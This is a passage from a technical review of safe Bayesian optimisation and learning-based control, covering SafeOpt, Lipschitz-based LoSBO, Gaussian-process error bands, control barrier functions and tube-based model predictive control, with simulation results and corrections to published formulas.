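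The main objection is that tuning the constant can itself cause violations. An engineer could start with β = 2 and raise it after each violation until the violations stop, but SafeOpt is meant for systems where even one violation is unacceptable. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues therefore insist that there be no tuning phase and that every parameter on which safety depends be right from the start. If a crash merely wastes an experiment, they would prefer a method that accepts a few crashes and explores faster.

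### Three sets of 10,000 runs

To find out whether a fixed β causes actual violations, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues ran SafeOpt on a simulated function of norm 10 in the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel. They set the threshold slightly below the function's average, so that part of the domain was unsafe. For L they took the steepest slope on a fine grid and added 10%. Each run started from a random safe input, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 on the readings. They repeated the run 10,000 times for each of three bands:

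- With β = 2, 2,862 runs included a violation.
- With the proven β for δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10, no run did.
- With the same formula but a norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs did.

Entering a norm bound of 2.5 instead of 10 lowers β by 7.5. In the third set, the formula, kernel and noise model were all correct, so the wrong norm bound alone raised the failure rate to more than 13%, when 1% was permitted.

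One test function with 2,862 failures is enough to refute the general claim that β = 2 provides a 99% guarantee, but it cannot show how often failures occur for a typical function. The conclusion that the proven band is safe for other functions rests on the proof, because 10,000 runs without a violation on a single function cannot establish it.

A wider test with 100 functions puts the numbers in proportion. The algorithms ran 10,000 times on each function:

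| Band in SafeOpt | Violations, average | Violations, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven β, norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven β, norm set to 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven β, norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the value at the input the algorithm would recommend, measured from the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible value. The rates for the worst function exactly match those from the single-function test, so the function used in that test was evidently the hardest of the hundred. On average, β = 2 led to violations in about 4% of runs, far below the 27% in the earlier test of two-σ bands without optimisation.

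The table also supports the users who found rigorous bands too wide. Even with the exact norm, which nobody knows in practice, 30% of the runs did not start. With a norm bound twice as large as necessary, more than two thirds of the runs did not start.

In another test, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues used Matérn kernels and the correct norm but gave the GP a length-scale four times too long. For the worst function, 943 of 10,000 runs with the proven β led to a violation. (They also print a rate of 12.57% over all runs, which cannot be right if the worst function failed in only 9.43%.)

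### Certifying inputs without the GP

SafeOpt uses the GP band twice, to decide which inputs are safe and to choose among them. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues separate these tasks in an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation). The GP only chooses. The certificate comes from the slope limit L and a limit m on the noise, |εᵢ| ≤ m, the same kind of limit as in set-membership estimation. An input x joins the safe set if, for some earlier reading yᵢ at xᵢ,

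yᵢ − m − L·d(xᵢ, x) ≥ h.

The proof takes one line. The slope limit gives the first inequality, the noise limit the second and the test the third:

f(x) ≥ f(xᵢ) − L·d(xᵢ, x) ≥ yᵢ − m − L·d(xᵢ, x) ≥ h.

This argument does not involve δ, so if L and m are correct, no experiment is ever unsafe. It also does not involve the kernel, its length-scale or β, so an engineer can change them during the run to speed up the search. Making these changes in SafeOpt would invalidate its guarantee.

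With a reading of 1.0, m = 0.05, L = 2 and h = 0.6, LoSBO certifies every input within 0.175 of the measured one as safe. A certified input may have a true value of exactly h, so its reading can be as low as h − m. Such a reading looks like a violation and could trigger an emergency stop, even though the input is safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues suggest subtracting 2m instead of m if such false alarms are a serious problem. Certified inputs then satisfy f(x) ≥ h + m, so their readings never fall below h. In the example, this reduces the certified distance to 0.15.

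In the test with 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%. It did better than SafeOpt with the proven β and the correct norm, and slightly better than SafeOpt with β = 2. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues attribute this to LoSBO's use of an optimistic β = 2 to choose experiments, where optimism cannot cause a violation.

The test conditions suited LoSBO well. Its slope limit came from the true function, and the noise never exceeded 0.01. LoSBO subtracts the noise margin from each reading and never averages, so larger noise hurts it more. If the true clearance is 1.0, the threshold 0.6 and the noise margin m = 0.5, LoSBO cannot certify any point as safe from a reading of 1.0, because subtracting the margin leaves only 0.5. Repeating the measurement helps only if a reading exceeds 1.1, whereas a GP could average the noise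 away. The functions also had only one input dimension, and each run had only 20 experiments. LoSBO also has no counterpart to SafeOpt's exploration theorem. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues suspect that it sometimes fails to explore properly, though they observed no such case.

LoSBO makes it easier to tune several parameters at once. SafeOpt needs a finite list of candidates, and a grid with 100 values for each of six parameters has 10¹² points. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around the measured inputs, with radius (yᵢ − m − h)/L. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB uses a standard optimiser to search each ball for the highest value of μ(x) + βσ(x). It ignores expanders, but in one dimension it performed only slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with the proven β.

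### Where the slope limit comes from

LoSBO can be criticized for replacing one unknown constant, the norm bound, with another, an upper limit on the slope. Stenger and colleagues note that this limit is not trivial to determine in practice. Data alone cannot supply either constant. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues also reject methods that estimate the slope from measurements, because those measurements would already have to be safe.

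A user who trusts a norm bound gets a slope limit for free. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, when k(x, x) is the same at every input,

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ B·√(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x'))),

which for the squared-exponential kernel is at most B/ℓ times the distance. Tokmak and colleagues, in their work on scenario programming, and *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) use this relation instead of a separate Lipschitz constant. But it again makes safety depend on B, and the resulting limit can be very loose. For the test functions of norm 10 and length-scale 0.14, it is 71.

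The argument for the slope limit L is that engineers can interpret it. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, consider controller tuning and conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently be made reliably safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a norm bound. In their view, a slope limit can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and practitioners have to judge case by case whether it is credible.

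Controller tuning can make this judgement hard. For example, if a system multiplies its deviation from the target by a constant a at every step, the initial deviation will have been multiplied by a³⁵⁰ after 350 steps. The slope of this factor with respect to a is about 0.000006 at a = 0.95, 350 at a = 1 and 9 billion at a = 1.05. A slope limit estimated from simulations of only well-behaved controllers would be far too low, while a limit that holds everywhere would prevent any exploration.

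If f is continuous, the slope limit only has to hold where f ≥ h, because f must reach h before it can fall below it. If the deviation may at most double, a can be no larger than 1.002, and within that range the slope stays below 700. This limit is still cautious for most of the range. Even without noise, a single experiment extends the certified range of a by less than 0.003, so getting from 0.95 to 1 takes at least 18 experiments.

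In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own slope and noise limit. They used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car, with one lap of the track per experiment. Their printed formula for the safe set uses the distance from any safe input, but their proof requires the distance from the input that produced the reading. In simulation, the method performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC. On the car, it improved the initial controller without violating any constraints, including the requirement to stay on the track. They suggest setting the slope limits using a sensitivity analysis or simulation data, which they say gives "a reasonable estimate". The proof requires an upper limit, so the engineer still has to decide how much to add to that estimate.

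## Keeping a controlled system within its constraints at the next step

In a tuning run, one certificate covers a whole flight or lap, but a controller that relies on learned dynamics needs one for every input it applies, because each input moves the system to a new state. Here the error band surrounds the unknown part of the dynamics, and a constraint on the next state becomes a constraint on the current input.

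### From a band to a limit on the input

Teutsch and colleagues use a test system with one state x and one input u:

next state = 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x).

The controller knows everything here except f, of which it has noisy readings. The next state must be at least 0.05x, and the actuator allows only inputs between −2.05 and 2.05. If the band contains f, the lowest possible next state is 0.5x + u − 1 + μ(x) − η(x). The controller therefore replaces the original constraint by the stricter one

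0.5x + u − 1 + μ(x) − η(x) ≥ 0.05x.

This is constraint tightening, with the half-width as the margin. Solving for the input gives

u ≥ 1 − 0.45x − μ(x) + η(x).

Since u cannot exceed 2.05, a certified input exists only if

η(x) ≤ 1.05 + 0.45x + μ(x).

At x = 0 with μ(0) = 0, the controller has no certified input if the band's half-width exceeds 1.05, even though f(0) is in fact zero and every input from 1 to 2.05 would be safe.

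A narrower band still has a price. The controller in this test minimises the squared next state plus the squared input. At x = 0, with a correct prediction, the results are:

| Half-width η(0) | Smallest certified input | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.05 | 2.05 | 5.3 |
| 1.2 | none | – |

The selection effect described earlier also arises here, because the states result from earlier inputs, which depended on the noisy prediction. The band therefore has to be uniform.

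### How often a certified input exists

Teutsch and colleagues compared the bands by counting how many of 1,000 test states between −2 and 2 had a certified input, with δ = 0.001 and up to 1,000 readings. The self-normalised band gave the lowest success rate. With few readings, the band based on the length of the noise vector led their grid band by less than 1.1%, but the grid band soon overtook it. After 1,000 readings, the grid band had the largest set of states with a certified input, and its control costs were close to those of a controller given f.

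The gap between the self-normalised band and the other two has a simple explanation. The norm bound in this test is B = 1. At a state far from all readings, σ(x) is 1 and the prediction is 0, so the grid band has a half-width of about 1 and certifies an input wherever x is above −0.11. That is 53% of the test states, before any data. If λ equals the noise variance, the self-normalised factor is at least 4.7 for this δ, and the half-width would have to be below 1.95 even at x = 2. The self-normalised band therefore certifies nothing at unexplored states. (The doubled determinant term in its printed formula, mentioned earlier, widens it further.)

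With chi-squared noise, the success rate was 71.6% after 1,000 readings for the sub-exponential band, but it dropped to zero after about 50 readings for the grid-based truncation band. The Chebyshev band and Chowdhury and Gopalan's band never certified an input. All of these controllers could have used the limit |f| ≤ B wherever it was tighter than their band, and with B = 1 none would then have scored below the same 53%.

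A success rate measures feasibility but not coverage, so a zero-width band around a good prediction would score close to 100% without providing any guarantee. When f is known exactly, every test state has a safe input, but near x = −0.16 the margin is only 0.004, so no realistic band would reach 100%.

### The norm of the test function

The test function is f(x) = exp(−x²)·sin(10x), and B = 1 is too small for it. Teutsch and colleagues write their kernel as exp(−(x − x')²/l²) with l = √2/20. In the convention used here, with 2ℓ² in the denominator, the length-scale is ℓ = 0.05. The Fourier formula for the norm then gives, up to a negligible term,

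‖f‖² = exp(50ℓ²/(1 − ℓ²)) / (4ℓ√(1 − ℓ²)) ≈ 5.67,

so the norm is about 2.4. Taking √2/20 itself as the length-scale would still give 2.1. Restricting f to the interval from −2 to 2 does not reduce the norm, because functions in this space are analytic and their values on an interval determine them everywhere. Two function values are enough to rule out B = 1. At x = ±0.157 the function equals ±0.976, and the two inputs are more than six length-scales apart, so any function with these values has a norm of at least 1.38.

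The proofs therefore do not cover this test. The bands may still have contained f. Before any data, the band from −1 to 1 does contain it, since |f| stays below 0.98, but Teutsch and colleagues do not report coverage for the control test. The success rates are too favourable, because with a valid B of 2.4 the half-width at unexplored states would be 2.4 and no test state would have a certified input at the start. The grid band would also lose its advantage at those states, although it might keep one near the data.

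### Barrier functions

Under the constraint in this test, the next state from any x ≥ 0 is at least 0.05x, which is also non-negative. If a certified input exists at every non-negative state, the state stays non-negative, even though the controller looks only one step ahead.

*Control barrier functions* extend this idea to systems in continuous time, such as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f describes the drift and g the effect of the input. A barrier function b(x) is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. (The stochastic barrier function of Reed and colleagues, in contrast, is high where the system is unsafe.) For a car behind another car, b could be the distance minus 1.8 times the speed, which demands a gap of 1.8 seconds. The input must satisfy

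ḃ(x, u) = ∇b(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(b) = 2b, for instance, b may shrink, but no faster than exp(−2t), so it never reaches zero. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach.

A *safety filter* applies this condition to an existing controller. At each moment it selects the permitted input closest to the controller's output. When f and g are known, the condition is linear in u, so minimising the squared distance subject to it is a quadratic programme, which computers solve very quickly.

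With learned dynamics, the lower edge of a band on ḃ takes the place of ḃ. If only f is unknown, the half-width does not depend on u and the problem remains a quadratic programme. If g is unknown too, an error in g has a greater effect the larger the input. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, model each component of f(x) + g(x)u as one function of state and input, with the kernel

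k_f(x, x') + Σⱼ uⱼ k_gⱼ(x, x') u'ⱼ.

The prediction is then linear in u, and the variance is quadratic in u. The half-width contains the square root of the variance, which is the length of a vector that depends linearly on u. A constraint that requires such a length to be at most a linear expression is a *second-order cone constraint*. The problem is still convex, and standard solvers can handle it.

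For example, suppose that at the boundary of the safe region the model predicts ḃ = −1 + u. Let the standard deviation be 0.2 for the drift and σ_g for the coefficient of u, with uncorrelated errors and β = 2. A certified input has to satisfy

−1 + u − 2√(0.2² + σ_g²u²) ≥ 0.

| σ_g | Certified inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | u ≥ 1.4 |
| 0.3 | u ≥ 2.625 |
| 0.5 | none |

In the last row, the margin √(0.16 + u²) exceeds u however large the input is, so even an unlimited actuator would not help without better knowledge of g.

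### When no input passes the test

Many safe-control methods assume that a certified input always exists or that a backup controller can take over. Capone and colleagues do without a backup controller and let the system gather data when the filter finds no certified input. They assume that the true system always has some input with

ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α(b(x)) + ε

for a known margin ε > 0. The filter requires the lower edge to be at least −α(b(x)) + ε/2. When no input achieves this any more, the controller applies the input with the highest *upper* edge for a short time Δt, takes a noisy reading of ẋ and updates the GP.

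Nothing certifies this exploratory input. Safety comes instead from a limit on how often the controller can need one. The upper edge at the chosen input is at least −α(b(x)) + ε, because some input truly achieves that value. The lower edge there is at most −α(b(x)) + ε/2. The half-width is therefore at least ε/4, which means that the controller only explores where it has much to learn. The information gain limits the total variance that such readings can encounter. If k(x, x) ≤ 1 and L_b is the Lipschitz constant of b, the number of exploratory readings is at most

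N = 32β²L_b²Γ / (ε² ln(1 + 1/λ)),

where Γ is the sum of the maximum information gains for the components of the state. (Both β and Γ grow with the number of readings, so N has to satisfy the inequality with its own β and Γ.)

The controller must collect the readings before the system reaches the boundary. If α(b) can fall by at most D per second, exploration lowers it by at most D·Δt per reading. When α(b) is below ε/2, the filter does not let b fall further, so only exploration can use up the remaining ε/2. A sampling interval below ε/(2DN) is therefore short enough. With ε = 1, β = 5, L_b = 1, λ = 0.01 and Γ = 10, N is about 1,700, and for D = 10 the controller would need a reading every 0.00003 seconds. In the theorem by Capone and colleagues, the inequality for Δt is the wrong way round, as a lower limit, although their explanation and proof require frequent readings.

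Their band also needs a correction. It uses the noise variance as λ but still multiplies the noise term of β by the noise standard deviation, while the proven formula multiplies it by R/√λ, which is 1 for that λ. For a standard deviation of 0.1, the printed noise term is about a tenth of the proven one. A wider band would require more readings, since N grows with β².

In simulation, the method worked at very high sampling rates. The car's model started with no knowledge of the dynamics except kernel parameters fitted to ten data points. With a reading every 0.00001 seconds, b stayed positive for all 100 seconds, and the controller stopped exploring after about 6 seconds. In a second test, with a simulated quadrotor that had to stay above the ground, exploration took about 2 seconds. Capone and colleagues then repeated both tests with 100 starting states at various sampling rates. Some runs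 failed at low rates, but fewer than when the controller explored with random inputs. Taking 100,000 noisy acceleration readings per second would be hard to achieve on a real machine. The successful runs also do not confirm the theoretical interval.

### One certificate for a whole safe region

The controller in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* uses the band only once, to choose its gains, and does not solve an optimisation problem at every step. The drift f is unknown, but g is known, and the inputs can push the state in every direction, which requires at least as many inputs as state variables. The quadrotor in the previous example has four inputs and ten state variables, so this controller cannot be used on it.

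The design replaces the state by new coordinates,

z = (x − x_c)/b(x),

where x_c is a point inside the safe region. As x approaches the boundary, b(x) tends to zero and z goes to infinity, so any limit on the length of z keeps the state inside. The region must be bounded and suitably shaped, so that z grows steadily along every ray from x_c to the boundary.

The controller cancels the predicted drift and pulls z towards zero with a gain c. Near the boundary, the change of coordinates magnifies any error in the predicted drift. A second feedback term, with gain d, grows with the same magnification and outweighs the error. Let ē be the largest model error that the band permits in the safe region, and let v̄ limit the external command. If z starts with length at most M, it stays within M provided that

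v̄²/c² + ē²/(2cd) ≤ M².

Because the theory sets no limit on the input, larger gains can keep the system safe even when the error band is wide. But the design also makes any two trajectories with the same command converge, and the condition for that restricts d. In the first simulation, an oscillator with a five-lobed safe region, c was 2, d was 0.00006 and M was 1.25. With these values, the inequality allows a model error of at most 0.019 anywhere in the region, and less when there is an external command.

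The model had 1,500 readings and a self-normalised band with a stated confidence of 0.998. The band held in all 200 repetitions of the learning step with new data. This result alone supports a failure rate below about 1.5%, while the theoretical limit is 0.2%. The norm bound came from the simulation model, which was the function the GP was supposed to learn, so an engineer with a real system could not obtain it this way.

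### How far a tracking controller can stray

A robot often has to follow a planned movement, and safety then depends on how far it can deviate. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* covers systems with a position x₁ and a velocity x₂ that obey

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = f(x) + u.

Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in position and velocity, and combine them into r = a·e₁ + e₂ with a gain a > 0. The controller subtracts the predicted f from the input and adds feedback with a second gain q, so that

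ṙ = f(x) − μ(x) − q·r.

If the half-width is at most η̄ in the region where the system moves, |r| shrinks whenever it exceeds η̄/q, so in the long run |r| is at most η̄/q. Since ė₁ = −a·e₁ + r, the long-run position error is at most η̄/(aq). The system also has to stay in the region where the band holds, including while a large initial error decays.

The published theorem gives a smaller limit, η/(q√(a² + 1)), for the length of the error vector (e₁, e₂). This limit fails when the model error is a constant η, because the system then settles at e₂ = 0 and e₁ = η/(aq). For a = 1, as in the simulations, this is 41% above the published limit. The proof idea is sound, but the last step, from r back to e₁ and e₂, is wrong.

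The first simulation showed how the limit depends on the data. All 81 training points had positions between 0 and 3, while the planned movement swung between −2 and 2. Both the limit and the actual error grew at negative positions, where there was no data. The second simulation used a two-joint robot arm moving in a plane, with a feedback gain of 7 and a failure probability of 1%. Its 81 training points covered only about 1% of the four-dimensional domain of joint angles and velocities. The joints converged to their planned movements, and a plot marked the part of the workspace that the arm could still reach after the initial phase. People or objects outside that area would be safe. The corrected limit would allow joint-angle errors 41% larger, so the marked area would have to grow. The guarantee also relies on the GP prior, so it holds only on average over functions drawn from that prior.

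An engineer can reduce the tracking error with more data or with a higher gain. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove that m readings within a distance ρ of x ensure

σ²(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)²/(k(0) + λ/m)

for kernels that depend only on distance and decrease with it. Suppose the position error may be at most 0.1, with a = 1, q = 2 and the factor β = 9.6 from the earlier two-dimensional example. The half-width must then be at most 0.2 and σ at most 0.021. For a squared-exponential kernel with k(0) = 1 and λ = 0.01, 30 readings within 0.01 length-scales of each state along the path are enough. If the engineer raises q to 20 instead, a single reading within 0.18 length-scales is enough. The theorem attaches no cost to the higher gain, because it assumes noise-free measurements of the state and ignores the limits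 of the motors.

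## Planning several steps ahead under model error

A certificate that the next step is safe does not cover later steps. A car can still be clear of a wall at the next step but already be moving too fast to stop in time. A controller therefore has to plan several steps ahead, but model errors compound over those steps because each predicted state is an input to the next prediction.

### How the error grows over a horizon

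Take a system with one state and the dynamics

next state = f(x) + u,

where f is unknown but its slope lies between 1.3 and 1.5. Suppose the error band has half-width η = 0.1 wherever the plan leads. Let x̂ be the predicted state and e an upper limit on its distance from the true state x. The model predicts μ(x̂) + u, so the next error is at most

|f(x) − μ(x̂)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x̂)| + |f(x̂) − μ(x̂)| ≤ Le + η,

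with L = 1.5. The limit on the error thus follows the rule e⁺ = Le + η, starting from e = 0 because the controller knows the current state.

Feedback reduces L. The later states are unknown at planning time, but the controller will measure them when it reaches them. The plan can therefore use the input u = v − (x − x̂), where v is the planned input and x − x̂ is the measured deviation. Each step then multiplies the existing deviation by a factor between 0.3 and 0.5, so L = 0.5.

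| Step | e without feedback (L = 1.5) | e with feedback (L = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

If the state must stay below 1, a plan without feedback has to keep the fourth predicted state below 0.19, while a plan with feedback only has to keep it below 0.81. After ten steps the error limit is 11.3 without feedback, but with feedback it never exceeds η/(1 − L) = 0.2. Feedback requires keeping some of the actuator's range in reserve, because the applied input can differ from the planned one by as much as e.

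### Tubes, terminal sets and replanning

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses plans of this kind. At every step the controller optimises a sequence of inputs over a fixed horizon, applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again. The sets that contain the possible states at each step of the plan, here the intervals x̂ ± e, form a *tube*. A plan is safe over its horizon if the whole tube satisfies the constraints.

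But the planning horizon is finite, so the car may reach its last planned step at full speed in front of the wall. The controller therefore also requires the last set of the tube to lie inside a *terminal safe set*, a set of states from which a known backup controller can satisfy the constraints forever. For the car, this set could contain all states in which it drives slowly in the middle of its lane.

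The terminal set also makes replanning possible. After the controller applies the first input of a safe plan, the remaining inputs followed by the backup controller form another safe plan of the same length. If this continuation always satisfies the constraints of the optimisation problem, a solution at one step implies a solution at the next, a property called *recursive feasibility*. It can fail when the controller updates its model between steps, or when the tube computation is too coarse to certify the continuation.

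### Ellipsoids with a way back

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extends a method from *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018). The next state is h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is a known approximate model and a GP learns its error g. There is no process noise, and the controller knows its current state exactly when it plans.

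The tube consists of ellipsoids. To get from one ellipsoid to the next, the method linearises h at the centre, which turns the ellipsoid into another ellipsoid. It then adds a box that covers everything the linear model leaves out. In each coordinate the half-width of this box is

βσ + L_g r + L_h r²/2,

where σ is the GP's standard deviation at the centre and r is the largest distance from the centre within the ellipsoid. The constant L_g limits the slope of g, and L_h limits how fast the slope of h changes. An ellipsoid around the box, combined with the linearised one, gives the next set. (The printed formula for an ellipsoid around a box with half-widths bⱼ omits a square. In p dimensions the matrix should have the entries p·bⱼ².) A variant also linearises the GP's prediction, so it needs no slope limit for the unknown g.

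For an ellipsoid with centre p and matrix Q, a linear constraint aᵀx ≤ b becomes

aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b.

This again tightens the constraints, with the square root as the margin. Planned feedback shrinks the ellipsoids, but Koller and colleagues fix the feedback gains in advance because optimising them as well was numerically difficult.

The method does not rely on recursive feasibility. If the solver finds no new plan, the controller keeps following the last one it found and switches to the backup controller at the end. Every plan leads back to the terminal set, so the system always has a certified path to it.

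Koller and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. The known model ignored friction and used too small a mass. The GP started with 25 readings from inside the terminal set, and the algorithm looked for the most informative readings from which it could still plan a return to that set. With a horizon of one step, it could explore only a narrow region around the terminal set. A horizon of four steps gave the best results in 300 iterations. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the terminal set, which slowed exploration.

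These tests used a scaling factor of β = 2 because the authors considered the theoretical value too conservative. The backup controller and the terminal set came from the true dynamics, which an engineer with a real pendulum would not know. The theorem therefore does not cover these experiments, although they do show how the planner behaves.

In a second test, a cart had to balance a pole while driving towards a goal near the end of its rail. Koller and colleagues compared their method, using a two-step return plan, with a planner that only limited the approximate probability of a violation at each step and had no fallback. There were 48 runs per setting:

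| Steps planned for performance | Failures without return plan | Failures with return plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% |

With 15 steps, the average cost was 163 with the return plan, only slightly above the 153 for successful runs without it. With five steps, the safe version avoided crashes but performed the task poorly, with a cost above 1,000. Even if the 48 runs were independent, zero failures would only support a failure rate below about 6%.

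### One δ for the whole run

The method's theorem concerns the probability that the system satisfies its constraints at all times. If each step had a separate guarantee instead, the risk allowed at each step would add up as it does over a tuning run, but faster, because a controller running at 20 steps per second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds.

Uniform coverage avoids this accumulation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains g at all inputs and after every update simultaneously. When it does, the first ellipsoid contains the next state, so the second contains the state after that, and so on to the end of the plan. The same holds for every later plan, including those the controller discards. No other randomness can cause a violation, so the probability of any violation is at most δ, however long the system runs.

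Koller and colleagues state their assumption for a finite number of inputs at each step, but the planner uses the band to choose those inputs. The norm-based band they refer to covers all inputs, so the argument still holds.

The argument also accounts for g being the same function at every step. In a planner that treats the model error as independent noise at each step, errors tend to cancel. With L = 1, independent zero-mean errors of size 0.01 typically add up to 0.1 over a hundred steps, whereas errors of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1.

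### Process noise

Real systems are also subject to disturbances such as wind, which change the state itself and not just the reading. If the disturbance in each step is at most w̄ in size, the rule for the error becomes

e⁺ = Le + η + w̄.

With feedback and η = 0.1, disturbances of up to w̄ = 0.05 raise the limit on the error from 0.2 to 0.3. Collecting data can shrink η, but even a perfect model would leave an error of up to 0.1. Each measured next state in the training data also contains a disturbance, so the noise parameter R has to cover the disturbances.

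The guarantee holds for the whole run if the disturbance is bounded. Gaussian disturbances are unbounded, so a tube of fixed width eventually fails even if the band is correct. If the tube allows for three standard deviations, the probability of a larger disturbance within 1,000 steps is 93%. For unbounded noise, the user has to allocate some failure probability to every step or accept a weaker requirement than satisfying the constraints at all times.

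### A learned band in an existing controller

An engineer who already has a robust controller may not need a new planning method. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe used a predictive controller by Soloperto and colleagues (2018) for a mass-spring-damper system. The linear part of the dynamics is known, and the controller treats an unknown, velocity-dependent friction force r as a disturbance. It needs a set of possible disturbances at each state, from which it computes its tightened constraints.

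In an example by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, position and velocity had to stay between −10 and 10, and the input between −3 and 3. The prior disturbance set allowed r to change the velocity by up to 7 per step, while the input can change it by at most 2.85. They replaced this set with the band μ ± βσ, computed from 100 noisy readings with δ = 0.001. This made the tightened constraints much less restrictive over the nine-step horizon. The controller stayed the same and still guaranteed constraint satisfaction and convergence to a neighbourhood of the target, now with probability at least 0.999.

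The printed formula for β omits a factor of 1/√λ, which makes a large difference here. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and a friction function of norm 2, the printed formula gives a β below 2.2. If λ equals the noise variance, the corrected value is above 11. The band is still useful, because σ is below 0.01 at every measured velocity, and even a generous upper limit on the corrected β gives a half-width of less than 0.35 there, compared with 7 for the prior set. Part of this reduction requires no data, because the kernel has a maximum of 4 and the norm bound alone restricts r to between −4 and 4.

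### Updating the model without losing the plan

Learning the band during operation can disturb recursive feasibility, while learning it once beforehand does not. A new reading usually narrows the band but also moves its centre, so the new band may include values that the old one excluded. A plan that was safe under the old band may then fail the safety test under the new one.

Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) solve this problem in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* by intersecting all the bands, as SafeOpt does, and letting the optimiser choose the centre of the tube from combinations of old and new predictions.

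Suppose the first band at some state runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and the second, with centre 1.3, from 1.0 to 1.6. Their intersection runs from 1.0 to 1.5. The largest possible error around the old centre, 1.0, is still 0.5, so the old plan remains valid. The largest error is 0.3 around the new centre and 0.25 around 1.25, which is a weighted combination of the two predictions. The optimiser can therefore always return to the old plan, but it may find a better one.

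Their tube has a fixed shape and a variable size s. Before operation, the engineer computes a feedback law and a measure of distance under which any two trajectories approach each other at rate ρ. In continuous time, the size of the tube then follows

ṡ = −(ρ − L_G)s + G_M η(z) + E_M,

where z is the predicted state. The constant G_M converts the half-width of the band into units of s, E_M accounts for a bounded disturbance, and L_G for the slope of the unknown function. The condition that defines ρ already allows for this slope, so subtracting L_G appears to count it twice and to make the tube wider than necessary.

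The design requires a norm bound, a known range for the slope of the unknown function, and bounded disturbances. It also requires a suitable feedback law, which may not exist for every system. The planner then only has to predict one number for the size of the tube, whereas the earlier method needs a matrix at each step.

The new tube also avoids a weakness of the ellipsoids, whose linearisation error grows with the square of their size. For example, an error bound that starts at zero and follows the rule e⁺ = 0.5e + e² + 0.1 reaches 0.57 after ten steps and 11 after fifteen. Without the squared term, it would never exceed 0.2. In a simulation by Dubied and colleagues, the ellipsoids of the 2018 method diverged after about one second of predicted flight, while the new tube stayed bounded.

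The simulated quadrotor had to fly over a hill, where an unknown force near the ground pushed it upwards. The GP started with 52 readings, and each plan covered 7.5 seconds in 0.15-second steps. When the GP was updated during the flight, the quadrotor reached the terminal set 6% sooner and had a 9% lower tracking cost than without updates.

These gains are modest, and the updates raised the average computing time per solver iteration from 51 to 89 milliseconds. Two iterations would take longer than one time step. Dubied and colleagues also assumed β = 3 and took the slope range from the true function, so the test does not show how the controller performs with a proven band.

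### A band with a fixed computing cost

With n readings, a full GP takes time proportional to n for each prediction and n² for each update. Many faster approximations exist, but they usually lack a uniform error bound. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bound for a model built from finitely many sine and cosine waves.

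The frequencies lie on a fixed grid, and the model keeps those with the largest weights in the kernel. With M such features, regression means estimating M coefficients, so prediction time is proportional to M and update time to M², however many readings there are.

Let Pf be the part of f that the retained waves can represent. The half-width of the band is

|f(x) − Pf(x)| + β_M σ(x).

The factor β_M is the self-normalised factor for the reduced kernel plus a term for the effect of the omitted waves on the training data. If the omitted part of f never exceeds ε, this term is at most ε√(n/λ). For a kernel with the same rapidly falling weights as the squared-exponential kernel, Jagdt and colleagues give a formula for ε that depends on the norm bound and the retained frequencies.

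The pendulum exploration was repeated with the band built into the planner of Koller and colleagues. For the first state variable, ε was 0.000005 and √λ was 0.0005. With 400 readings, the omitted waves add at most 0.2 to β_M, which already exceeds 20 because B = 20. Exploration with the new model gathered about as much information as with a full GP. The new model's computing time hardly depended on the number of initial readings, so it was faster than the full GP on large data sets.

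Unlike the two planners that fixed β at 2 or 3, this one used the proven formula for β. The user still has to supply the formula's inputs. Jagdt and colleagues estimated B from noise-free samples of the model error and fitted the kernel parameters to the initial data. The task was also easy, since the known model used a mass of 0.149 kg and the true mass was 0.15 kg. With two state variables and δ = 0.05 for each, the theorem guarantees safety at all times with 90% probability.

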